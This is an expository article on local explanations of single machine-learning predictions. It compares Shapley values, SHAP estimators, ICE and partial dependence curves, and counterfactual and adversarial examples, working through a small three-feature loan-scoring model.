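# Shapley values, individual conditional expectation curves and adversarial examples as explanations of a single prediction

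## Explaining one prediction: the terms and the example used throughout

A local explanation explains one prediction of a machine-learning model, such as why it scored a particular loan applicant above the cutoff or labelled a particular photograph a dog. A Shapley value assigns each input variable a share of the prediction. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction changes as one variable changes and the others stay fixed. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that receives a different decision. When applied to the same prediction, the three methods can single out different variables even when all three are computed correctly.

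*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a good example of why it is useful to explain single predictions. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the test messages. Explanations of individual predictions revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not, which was that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

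### A model small enough to check by hand

A trained model is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to past cases. The variables that go into it are its features: an income, the brightness of a pixel, the presence of a word in an email. What comes out for one case is the prediction. When the job is to sort cases into classes, the model usually produces a score, and a decision threshold turns the score into a decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set the threshold at zero, so that the sign of the score settles the matter. The following credit model works the same way:

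f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3

The bank approves the loan when f is above 0.

| Feature | Meaning | Values in the population | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | income | anything from −1 to 1, all equally likely | 0.5 |
| x2 | length of the loan | anything from −1 to 1, all equally likely | 0.2 |
| x3 | contract type | −1 or +1, with equal chance | −1 |

Income and length are rescaled so that −1 is the lowest value in the population, 0 the middle and +1 the highest. The two contract types are coded as −1 and +1 but have no natural order. All three features are independent, so the bank can't use an applicant's value on one to predict the other two.

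The applicant's score is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 × (−1) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the bank approves the loan. The population's average score is 0. Income averages 0, and so does the product of length and contract type, because the two are independent and each averages 0. Scores run from −5 to 5, so this applicant is approved by a small margin. Half of all applicants get their loan, and about 43% score higher than this one.

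The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here the inputs with a score of exactly 0. Its position depends on the contract type. On a −1 contract the bank approves anyone whose income is more than 1.5 times the length of the loan, and on a +1 contract anyone whose income is more than −1.5 times the length. The applicant has a −1 contract and a loan length of 0.2, so approval requires an income above 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The applicant's income is 0.5.

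Real credit models may have hundreds of features and no formula that fits on a line, which is why people need methods to explain them. With a toy model, the reader can see the right answer directly and compare it with what each method picks up and leaves out.

### Local and global

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across all cases. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the linear model as the standard example of a model that is easy to explain this way, because a single list of coefficients describes how each feature relates to the prediction in every case. Complex models have no such short summary, but their behaviour on a single case is often simple enough to describe.

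As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters globally may not matter for a single prediction, and vice versa. In the loan model, for example, contract type affects the score of nearly everyone in the population, but it makes no difference for an applicant whose loan has length 0, since 3 × 0 × x3 is 0 for either contract. A longer loan raises the score of everyone on a +1 contract and lowers the score of everyone on a −1 contract, so "longer loans help" and "longer loans hurt" are each wrong for half the population.

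### Four families of local explanation

The oldest and largest family of explanation methods gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a typical example, a passenger on the Titanic. A simple model gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being a woman accounts for the whole increase, while travelling third class lowers her chance and being an adult lowers it slightly.

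Shapley values are scores of this type, and so are the outputs of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a message, and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the predictions of the model being explained, not access to its internals. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) classes both LIME and Shapley values as additive feature attribution methods, in which the scores plus a constant equal or approximate the prediction.

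A gradient also consists of one number per feature, but each number is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases by a tiny amount from its current value. The gradient is useful for finding out how sensitive the prediction is to very small changes. It has no obvious meaning for a feature like contract type, which cannot change by a tiny amount.

ICE curves show how a prediction responds to larger changes in one feature. The analyst varies that feature across its range, holds the others at their actual values for the case, and plots the model's prediction at each step. A loan officer can read from the curve what the score would have been at any other income, all else equal. ICE curves don't divide the prediction among the features, and covering every feature requires a separate curve for each.

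Altered inputs can also explain a prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people affected by an automated decision what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The ideal counterfactual explanation changes as little as possible, though Wachter and colleagues add that several different ones may help a person more than the single closest. Such an explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts, without describing the model's inner workings.

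The search for adversarial examples is nearly the same as the search for counterfactuals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines them as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. The person searching wants to find the smallest change that makes the model fail. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes them as counterfactuals meant to deceive the model.

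An anchor is a rule that fixes some of the case's feature values, or ranges around them, so that most other cases that satisfy it get the same decision. Günther and colleagues define an anchor's precision as the share of cases satisfying the rule that receive the same decision, and its coverage as the share of the population that satisfies the rule. For the approved applicant, one anchor is "contract type −1, income at least 0.4, length at most 0.2". The lowest possible score under this rule is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so everyone who satisfies it gets a loan and its precision is 100%. Its coverage is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9% of applicants. An anchor suits a person who asks which facts were enough to settle the decision.

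The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* orders the families by how many features they use. Attribution methods such as LIME and Shapley values divide the prediction among all features, counterfactuals and anchors use a subset, and ICE looks at one feature at a time. The chapter also distinguishes actual model outputs from calculations based on them, which matters when someone has to defend a decision. Every point on an ICE curve is a model output, as is the decision attached to a counterfactual, so anyone with access to the model can enter the same input and check. A Shapley value or a LIME coefficient is calculated from many outputs and also depends on choices made in that calculation.

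*CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025), which proposes another scoring method, notes that different methods can rank the features differently for the same model and data, and that the field has no accepted ground truth to test the rankings against. Disagreement between two explanations is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong, since they may be correct answers to different questions. We need a few more terms to tell when that is the case.

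### Additive, interacting and correlated features

A feature is additive in a model when its effect on the prediction is the same whatever the values of the other features. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write this as f(x) = g(xS) + h(xC), where g depends only on the feature in question, xS, and h depends only on all the others, xC. Income is additive in the loan model, where raising it by 0.1 adds 0.2 to anyone's score.

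Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Length of loan and contract type interact because lengthening the loan by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score on a +1 contract and subtracts 0.3 on a −1 contract. Goldstein and colleagues use a simulated example with the same structure, in which each one-unit increase in one variable raises the outcome by 5 when a second variable is zero or more and lowers it by 5 when the second variable is negative.

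Interactions between features make it difficult to give each feature a score. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains that in a purely additive model, each feature makes the same contribution regardless of the order in which an analyst reveals the features. When features interact, the order matters. In the chapter's Titanic model, the contributions of a passenger's fare and class switch between positive and negative depending on which features came earlier.

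People easily confuse interaction, which is a property of the model, with correlation, which is a property of the data. Features are correlated when the value of one carries information about the value of another, as age does about years of work experience. A model can contain an interaction between uncorrelated features, as the loan model does, and it can simply add the effects of strongly correlated features, with no interaction between them.

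Correlation means that some combinations of values are rare or impossible. A 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience is an input outside the data. The training data contained nothing like it, but the model will still return a prediction. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 observations of two variables that were never both positive, and trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on them. Where both variables were positive, the forest's predictions kept rising, roughly in line with the pattern it had learned elsewhere. Another learning algorithm would probably have made different predictions there.

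This matters for explanation because most of the methods change some features and leave others alone, which can produce impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The problem cannot arise in the loan example, because its features are independent and every combination within their ranges occurs. Any disagreement among the three methods there must therefore have another cause.

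### Where the methods came from

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games with several players. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an evaluation of a player's prospects before play begins. It became a standard way to divide the proceeds of cooperation and has been applied in economics and politics.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions in 2010, treating the features as players. Earlier general-purpose methods masked one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. This procedure fails on the logical expression "1 OR 1". Masking either value alone leaves the result at 1, so the procedure wrongly concludes that neither value matters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead looked at every subset of features and proved that the resulting contributions were the Shapley values of a game. Because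 the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, they also provided a sampling method to approximate the contributions.

The other two methods both date from 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label, and found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network label correctly classified photographs as ostriches. They were studying blind spots in neural networks and did not offer the altered images as reasons for a decision. Goldstein and colleagues, who came from statistics, first posted their paper on ICE curves the same year. They started from partial dependence, a method Friedman published in 2001 that plots the average prediction as one feature varies. They plotted the separate curve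 for each case that goes into that average.

Lundberg and Lee gave the Shapley approach its present name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in 2017. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form, and that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable. SHAP was widely adopted after the paper and its free Python software were released. Shapley's 1953 formula requires knowing what each group of players can earn without the others. Most predictive models don't provide an equivalent figure, because they cannot run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee instead used the expected prediction given the known features, and allowed the features to be treated as independent to make the calculation manageable.

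## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its features

The loan applicant scored 0.4, compared with an average of 0, and Shapley values divide that difference among income, length of loan and contract type. In the games Shapley studied, players can join a group or stay out, and every possible group earns some amount. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's contribution depends on who else is at work, so a fair payment has to take every possible group into account.

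When the game is a prediction, the features are the players. The value function v stands in for the profit: v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, it is the average prediction, and with all of them known, it is the actual one. The Shapley value of feature j is

φj = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, including the empty set. The second bracket is what j adds to the features already known. The first is a weight. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for those two together.

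The weights come from treating the features as if they were revealed one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the prediction when j is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Three features have six orders. Feature j comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other features.

*SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, a set of lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, has a worked example with a model that predicts bike rentals. For one day, the model predicts 2,573 rentals, against an average of 4,515. The prediction rises by 120 if the humidity is revealed first, falls by 27 if it is revealed after the temperature, rises by 91 if it is revealed after the wind speed, and falls by 50 if it is revealed after both. The weighted average of these changes, +34, is the Shapley value for humidity. The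 values for temperature and wind speed are −1,654 and −322, and the three values add up to −1,942, the difference between the prediction and the average.

### Filling in the unknown features

Someone has to decide what to put in place of the unknown features. Chen and colleagues point out that until then, the game is undefined and the Shapley formula can't be applied.

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, such as 0 for every unknown feature, but the Shapley values then depend on what 0 stands for. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and explain its prediction for a man. Gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if the analyst codes men as 0, but −10 if the analyst codes women as 0 and men as 1, even though the model makes the same predictions. Using each feature's average as the baseline solves this problem, but it compares the man with a person who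 is half male and half female.

The two most common choices average over many cases instead. The marginal value function draws the unknown features from the reference data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(xS, X−S) ]

Here xS stands for the known values of the case, and X−S for the remaining features of a randomly drawn reference case. In practice the analyst pastes the applicant's known values into each reference case, runs the model on the result and takes the mean. The conditional value function uses only cases that share the known values:

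v(S) = E[ f(X) | XS = xS ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. When features are correlated, the versions can differ greatly, and the conditional version may credit a feature that the model never uses.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but common software such as KernelSHAP uses the marginal one. Chen and colleagues interpret the marginal version as an intervention on the numbers fed to the model, rather than on the income or weight they describe. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the marginal version for explaining the model itself and the conditional version for explaining the wider system the model belongs to.

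The conditional version is also harder to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider estimating it from matching cases in the training data. If nobody else has exactly this person's income, age or weight, revealing any one of these features leaves only this person as a match. The first feature revealed then moves the prediction to its final value and gets credit for the entire gap. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset was enough to cause this. Counting near matches helps, but they saw no clear way to decide how close a match must be.

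### The loan applicant's shares

In the loan example the features are independent, so both value functions give the same numbers. The applicant has an income of 0.5, a loan length of 0.2 and a contract value of −1, and the score is 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3.

| Known features | v(S) | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | the average score |
| income | 1 | 2 × 0.5; the product of length and contract averages 0 |
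| length | 0 | 3 × 0.2 × x3 averages 0 over the two contract types |
| contract type | 0 | 3 × x2 × (−1) averages 0 over all lengths |
| income and length | 1 | 1 + 0 |
| income and contract type | 1 | 1 + 0 |
| length and contract type | −0.6 | 3 × 0.2 × (−1); income averages 0 |
| all three | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 |

Income adds 1 whatever else is known, so its Shapley value is 1.0. Length adds nothing when it comes first or after income alone. It adds −0.6 both after contract type alone, with a weight of 1/6, and after both other features, with a weight of 1/3, so its Shapley value is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. The same calculation gives −0.3 for contract type. The three values sum to 0.4, the amount to be explained.

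### Why this formula

One could divide 0.4 among three features in endless other ways. The usual argument for Shapley's way is that it has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two.

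The applicant's shares follow from these properties without the formula. Additivity lets us treat the model's two terms separately. In 2·x1, length and contract type are null players, so income gets that term's whole gap of 1. In 3·x2·x3, income is a null player and the gap is −0.6. Length and contract type are symmetric, since either one alone leaves the average at 0, so each gets −0.3. By the uniqueness theorem, the four properties determine the shares in any game, because only the Shapley value has all of them.

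Lundberg and Lee stated the theorem with three different properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness gives a value of 0 to any feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as it did before, the feature's value does not fall. They considered symmetry redundant because they thought consistency implied it, and the Interpretable Machine Learning slides repeat this claim.

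Lundberg and Lee's three conditions do not imply symmetry, as van Batenburg (2025) showed with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. The counterexample is a rule that reveals the features in one fixed order and gives each whatever it adds at that point. In the order income, length, contract type, the applicant's shares would be 1, 0 and −0.6. This rule meets all three conditions, yet it treats length and contract type differently even though they are interchangeable in the game. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. Anyone who defends SHAP by its axioms must therefore assume symmetry too, which few people would object to.

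A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the value function v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that use Shapley's formula but fill in the unknown features differently and produce very different results. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". The properties hold for v, which can lack a symmetry that the model has.

A feature's Shapley value depends on how the analyst draws the unknown features, as an example in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows. A model recommends hiring someone as a mover only if the applicant is both male and a good lifter, so it treats the two features identically. But in the data 90% of applicants are male and only half are good lifters, so learning that an applicant is male changes the expected outcome less. For a man who lifts well, the marginal value function attributes 0.05 to being male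 and 0.45 to lifting. If the analyst instead draws the unknown features from all possible values with equal probability, each feature gets 0.375.

Two analysts who agree on a value function and on the four properties will get the same shares, so calling the shares "meaningless" seems too strong. But the theorem doesn't specify what the model should predict when only some of the features are known.

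### Additive models, and what a share leaves out

The formula becomes very simple when a model only adds up separate effects, f(x) = g1(x1) + ... + gd(xd). Under the marginal value function, each known feature contributes gj(xj) to v(S) and each unknown one contributes its mean, E[gj(Xj)]. Revealing feature j replaces the mean with the actual value, whatever else is known, so

φj = gj(xj) − E[gj(Xj)]

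In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For the applicant's income, this is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1.

A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction for a population. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) phrases the underlying question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and adds that the average may be an outcome nobody would expect. For instance, if a model outputs only 0 or 1 and its average prediction is 0.5, no case has that prediction.

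The share doesn't tell the applicant what would happen if a feature changed. Length and contract type both have a Shapley value of −0.3, but shortening the loan from 0.2 to 0 would raise the score by 0.6, and switching to the other contract would raise it by 1.2. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* traces this mismatch to the method's origin in game theory, where the aim was to divide a payoff among players. People who study a model usually want to know how the features affect its output. Sarpong and Commey stress that a share is a causal effect in the outside world only under assumptions about how the data came about, which studies rarely state.

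### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of features, which is 8 sets for three features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Each v(S) is an average over reference cases, so with 100 cases the model has to run up to 100 times per set.

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of the orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the program reveals the features one by one and records what each adds, which gives one estimate per feature. The R package in the textbook chapter uses 25 orders by default. For the loan applicant, length adds 0 in half of all orders and −0.6 in the other half, so an average over 25 random orders has a standard error of 0.06. Also running each order in reverse removes the error in this case, because length comes after contract type in exactly one order of each pair.

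Merrick and Taly draw a random reference case with each random order, so they can calculate a confidence interval that covers the error from sampling both. For a model that predicted 210 bike rentals in a certain hour, the interval for the contribution of the time of day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 samples and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that, for any set S, the average prediction plus the numbers of the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S). A set's weight in the regression is

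(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets weigh the most. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. The weights of the empty and the full set are infinite, which forces the numbers to add up exactly.

With these weights, the regression's solution is the set of Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces this result to 1988, and Lundberg and Lee discovered the parallel in econometrics while writing their paper. LIME fits a similar regression, but with rule-of-thumb weights that generally give different numbers.

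In the loan example, all six sets between the empty and the full one have equal weight, and the best fit is again 1.0, −0.3 and −0.3. The fit equals v(S) when length and contract type are both known or both unknown, but it is 0.3 too low when only one of them is known, because a sum of separate shares can't represent that the two features matter only in combination.

The full regression would still need all 2^d sets, so KernelSHAP uses a sample. Its estimates are much more accurate if the program also includes the complement of every set it draws, so that a set containing only income is paired with the set of everything except income. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explained this in *PolySHAP* by proving that paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features, although it never fits those terms. The estimates are therefore exact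 for a game with no interactions beyond pairs, like the loan model's. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which the four most accurate estimators were KernelSHAP, permutation sampling, a KernelSHAP variant that samples all set sizes equally often, and a method that fits decision trees to the game.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling but works only for models made of decision trees. A tree sends each case through a series of questions about its features to a leaf, which holds a prediction. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes how the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP handles unknown features. The algorithm follows the case's own answer when a question concerns a known feature; otherwise it follows both branches, weighting each by the proportion of training cases that took it. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution, so the algorithm can work leaf by leaf instead of listing every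 set of features.

This version of TreeSHAP uses neither the marginal nor the conditional value function. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), it is the most widely used version because it is fast, but it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. This is because the weights depend on the order of the splits. The weights of the two income branches are proportions of all training cases if the tree splits on income first, but only of the cases with a given contract type if it splits on contract type first. A second version of TreeSHAP uses explicit reference data, as the marginal value function requires. It is slower, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that the SHAP package limits it to 100 reference cases.

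### Compared with whom?

So far the loan applicant's reference data have been the whole population. The bank could just as well compare the applicant with people on the same contract, or with people whose loans it approved. The table gives the Shapley values for all three comparisons, computed with the marginal value function.

| Reference data | Average score | Income | Length | Contract type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
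| all applicants | 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| applicants with a −1 contract | 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| approved applicants | 1.72 | 0.56 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. Among people who all have a −1 contract, contract type can't account for any difference, so its share goes to length. Approved applicants have higher incomes than average, so this applicant's income stands out less. They also tend to have combinations of length and contract that raise the score, so this applicant's combination looks worse by comparison.

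Merrick and Taly found the same kind of shift in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model predicted a 0.28 risk of default for a borrower with a high income, which was high enough to reject the application. Compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the borrower's predicted risk. Compared with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons. An applicant who wants to know why they were rejected when others were accepted needs the second comparison.

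Merrick and Taly also proved that a feature's marginal Shapley value is the average of the values it gets when the case is compared with each reference case in turn. This average can hide large contributions of opposite sign. In the bike model, the time of day had a mean contribution of only 3 rentals, yet it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its contribution was positive against some hours and negative against others, and these mostly cancelled out.

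*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the analyst should choose the reference data to fit the question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different reference data change the quantity being estimated. Drawing more samples therefore won't make two explanations that use different reference data converge.

### Is a Shapley value local?

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, argue that SHAP is less local than its users think because its reference data come from the whole population. They simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C. In the first dataset, the outcome was X1 + 0.2·X2 for everyone. In the second, they changed the formula for group C only. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the model behaved identically in both cases, yet the SHAP value of X2 went from positive to negative.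 They got similar results with trained neural networks and with the true formulas, so errors in training can't be the cause.

Their alternative, VARSHAP, varies the features only slightly around the case and measures how much the prediction's variance falls when a feature becomes known. It was more stable in the experiment with the three groups. Across a set of benchmarks, its best versions had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for KernelSHAP with sampled reference data, although KernelSHAP came first on three of the six measures of faithfulness to the model. But in a linear model, a feature's VARSHAP value is minus its squared coefficient times the variance of the small changes, so it is the same for every applicant and doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the score.

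One reply follows from Merrick and Taly's account of Shapley values as comparisons. If the question is why this patient differs from patients in general, the model's behaviour for patients in general is part of the answer, so a change in group C ought to matter. People who want a more local answer can choose more local reference data. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) does this with Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference cases closer to the one being explained. The Shapley properties still hold, but the values now add up to the gap between the prediction and the neighbourhood's average prediction.

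Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested Neighbourhood SHAP on a model whose output switches sign when x1 crosses 0. Ordinary SHAP gave x1 the same value however far the case was from the switch, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave x1 a smaller value the further away the case was. The analyst has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and as it shrinks all the values approach 0, because very close neighbours get nearly the same prediction. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer the method as a complement to ordinary SHAP. Their test shows that an ordinary Shapley value doesn't measure how sensitive the model is near the case, though many users are likely to read it that way.

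### Features in images, video and text

A loan application comes with a list of features, but for an image or a text the analyst has to choose which parts count as players. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs, far too many to treat separately. Van Batenburg's example divides it into four large blocks, called superpixels, and turns a block black when it is "unknown". Other methods divide images into small patches or group the pixels that belong to one object.

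Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, applied Shapley values to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, treating each frame and each word as a feature. They removed a frame by setting all its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with whitespace. Individual frames received much smaller values than individual words. But in one model, which processed up to 180 frames per video, the frames together contributed a good deal, especially for videos about an hour long. Pollard and Wray therefore report both the total for each type of input and the average per feature.

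The grouping can also change how much credit the other features get. Suppose three words affect a prediction only when all three are present. Each gets a third of the effect. If the analyst treats two of them as a single phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get half.

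## Individual conditional expectation curves: changing one feature at a time

The applicant's ICE curve for loan length directly gives the score they would have received with a shorter loan, which the Shapley values did not provide.

### Drawing a curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a case and one of its features.
2. Choose a grid of values for that feature.
3. Make a copy of the case for each grid value, and put that value in place of the original one.
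4. Run the model on every copy.
5. Plot the predictions against the grid values and join the points.

For case i and feature j, the curve is

ICEi(z) = f(z, xi,−j)

where z is a grid value of feature j and xi,−j stands for the case's other features. Some authors call a single curve a ceteris paribus curve or profile, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, use "ICE plot" for a chart that contains many such curves.

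The lecture slides *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE) Plot* list three common grids: equally spaced values, a random sample of the values in the data, and quantiles of the data. The last two put more points where there are more cases. Goldstein and colleagues use every value that occurs in the training data. *What does a good day look like?* uses the American Time Use Survey to estimate how likely each participant would have been to have a better day than usual if they had spent more or less time on an activity. Its grid runs from 0 to 960 minutes in steps of 15, so each curve takes 65 predictions.

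The slides give an example with three cases and a feature that takes the values 1, 2 and 3. The first three rows of the table show each case's ICE curve, and the last row shows the average of the three curves.

| | Feature = 1 | Feature = 2 | Feature = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Case 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Case 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The row of averages is the partial dependence of the prediction on this feature. With N cases, the formula is

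PDj(z) = (1/N) Σ ICEi(z)

Averaging the ICE curves gives the partial dependence without running the model again. At the applicant's own value of a feature, the partial dependence equals the marginal value function with only that feature known. This connects ICE curves to Shapley values, which can be calculated from that value function.

### The loan applicant's curves

We get each of the three curves by fixing two of the applicant's three values (income 0.5, length 0.2, contract type −1) in 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 and varying the third.

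| Feature varied | Applicant's curve | Scores across the range | Decision switches at | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2·x1 − 0.6 | −2.6 to 1.4 | 0.3 | 2·x1 |
| Length | 1 − 3·x2 | 4 down to −2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Contract type | 1 + 0.6·x3 | 0.4 or 1.6 | no switch | 0 |

The income curve crosses 0 at 0.3, the boundary found earlier. The length curve shows that the bank would have approved a loan of any length below 1/3. Contract type has only two values, so its curve is just a pair of points. Switching to the other contract raises the score from 0.4 to 1.6, and the bank approves the loan either way.

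The partial dependence curve for income has the same slope as the applicant's curve. The one for length is flat at 0, although no applicant's length curve is flat. Half of the applicants' length curves have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of -3, so they cancel out when averaged.

A less balanced population produces a more misleading chart than a flat line, which may at least make an analyst suspicious. If 70% of applicants had a +1 contract, contract type would average 0.4 and the partial dependence for length would be 3 × 0.4 × x2 = 1.2·x2. Longer loans would appear to help, but this applicant's score would still fall by 0.3 for every 0.1 of added length.

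*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) states that if a model multiplies a function of one feature by a function of the others, partial dependence recovers the first function up to a constant factor. But in the term 3·x2·x3, that factor depends on the average contract type. It is 0 in the original population, and in the 70% population it has the wrong sign for everyone on a −1 contract. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) states more generally that partial dependence contains only a feature's main effect and no information about its interactions.

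### Parallel curves mean no interaction

If the feature doesn't interact with the others, the prediction has the additive form g(xS) + h(xC). The curves of cases i and k are h(xCi) − h(xCk) apart at every grid value, so they have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves that are not parallel show that the feature interacts with at least one other in the model. In the slides' example, cases 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart at every grid value, but the prediction for case 3 rises by 0.4 between the values 1 and 2, while the predictions for the others rise by 0.2.

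With hundreds of curves at different heights, such differences are hard to see. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its value at an anchor point z*:

cICEi(z) = f(z, xi,−j) − f(z*, xi,−j)

Goldstein and colleagues found the plots easiest to read with the anchor at the lowest or highest value in the data. With the anchor at −1, every loan applicant has the same centred income curve, 2·(x1 + 1), so the plot shows a single line. The centred length curves form two lines that start together at 0 and end at −6 for −1 contracts and at +6 for +1 contracts.

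A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead:

dICEi(z) = ∂f(z, xi,−j) / ∂z

Without interactions, the derivative is g′(z) for every case, so the plot again shows only one line. In the loan model, the slope is 2 everywhere for income, and −3 or +3 for length. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before estimating its slope. Below the plot, they draw the standard deviation of the slopes, which shows where in the feature's range the interactions occur. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* describes derivative plots as slow to compute and "rather impractical".

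Goldstein and colleagues applied both variants to a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average prediction hardly changed with the age of the homes, but the centred curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. The derivative plot showed that the curves split at an age of about 60, with slopes close to zero up to that age and a mix of positive and negative slopes above it. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall where they had fewer.

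### What partial dependence hid

Goldstein and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on simulated data, where they knew the answer. They drew 1,000 observations of three variables, each uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome was

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the interaction mentioned earlier, with a slope of +5 or −5 for X2. They fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The partial dependence on X2 was almost flat, but the ICE curves fell into two clear groups, one rising and one falling. For X3, the slopes differed between cases only from about −0.025 to 0.025, which is where the true formula switches.

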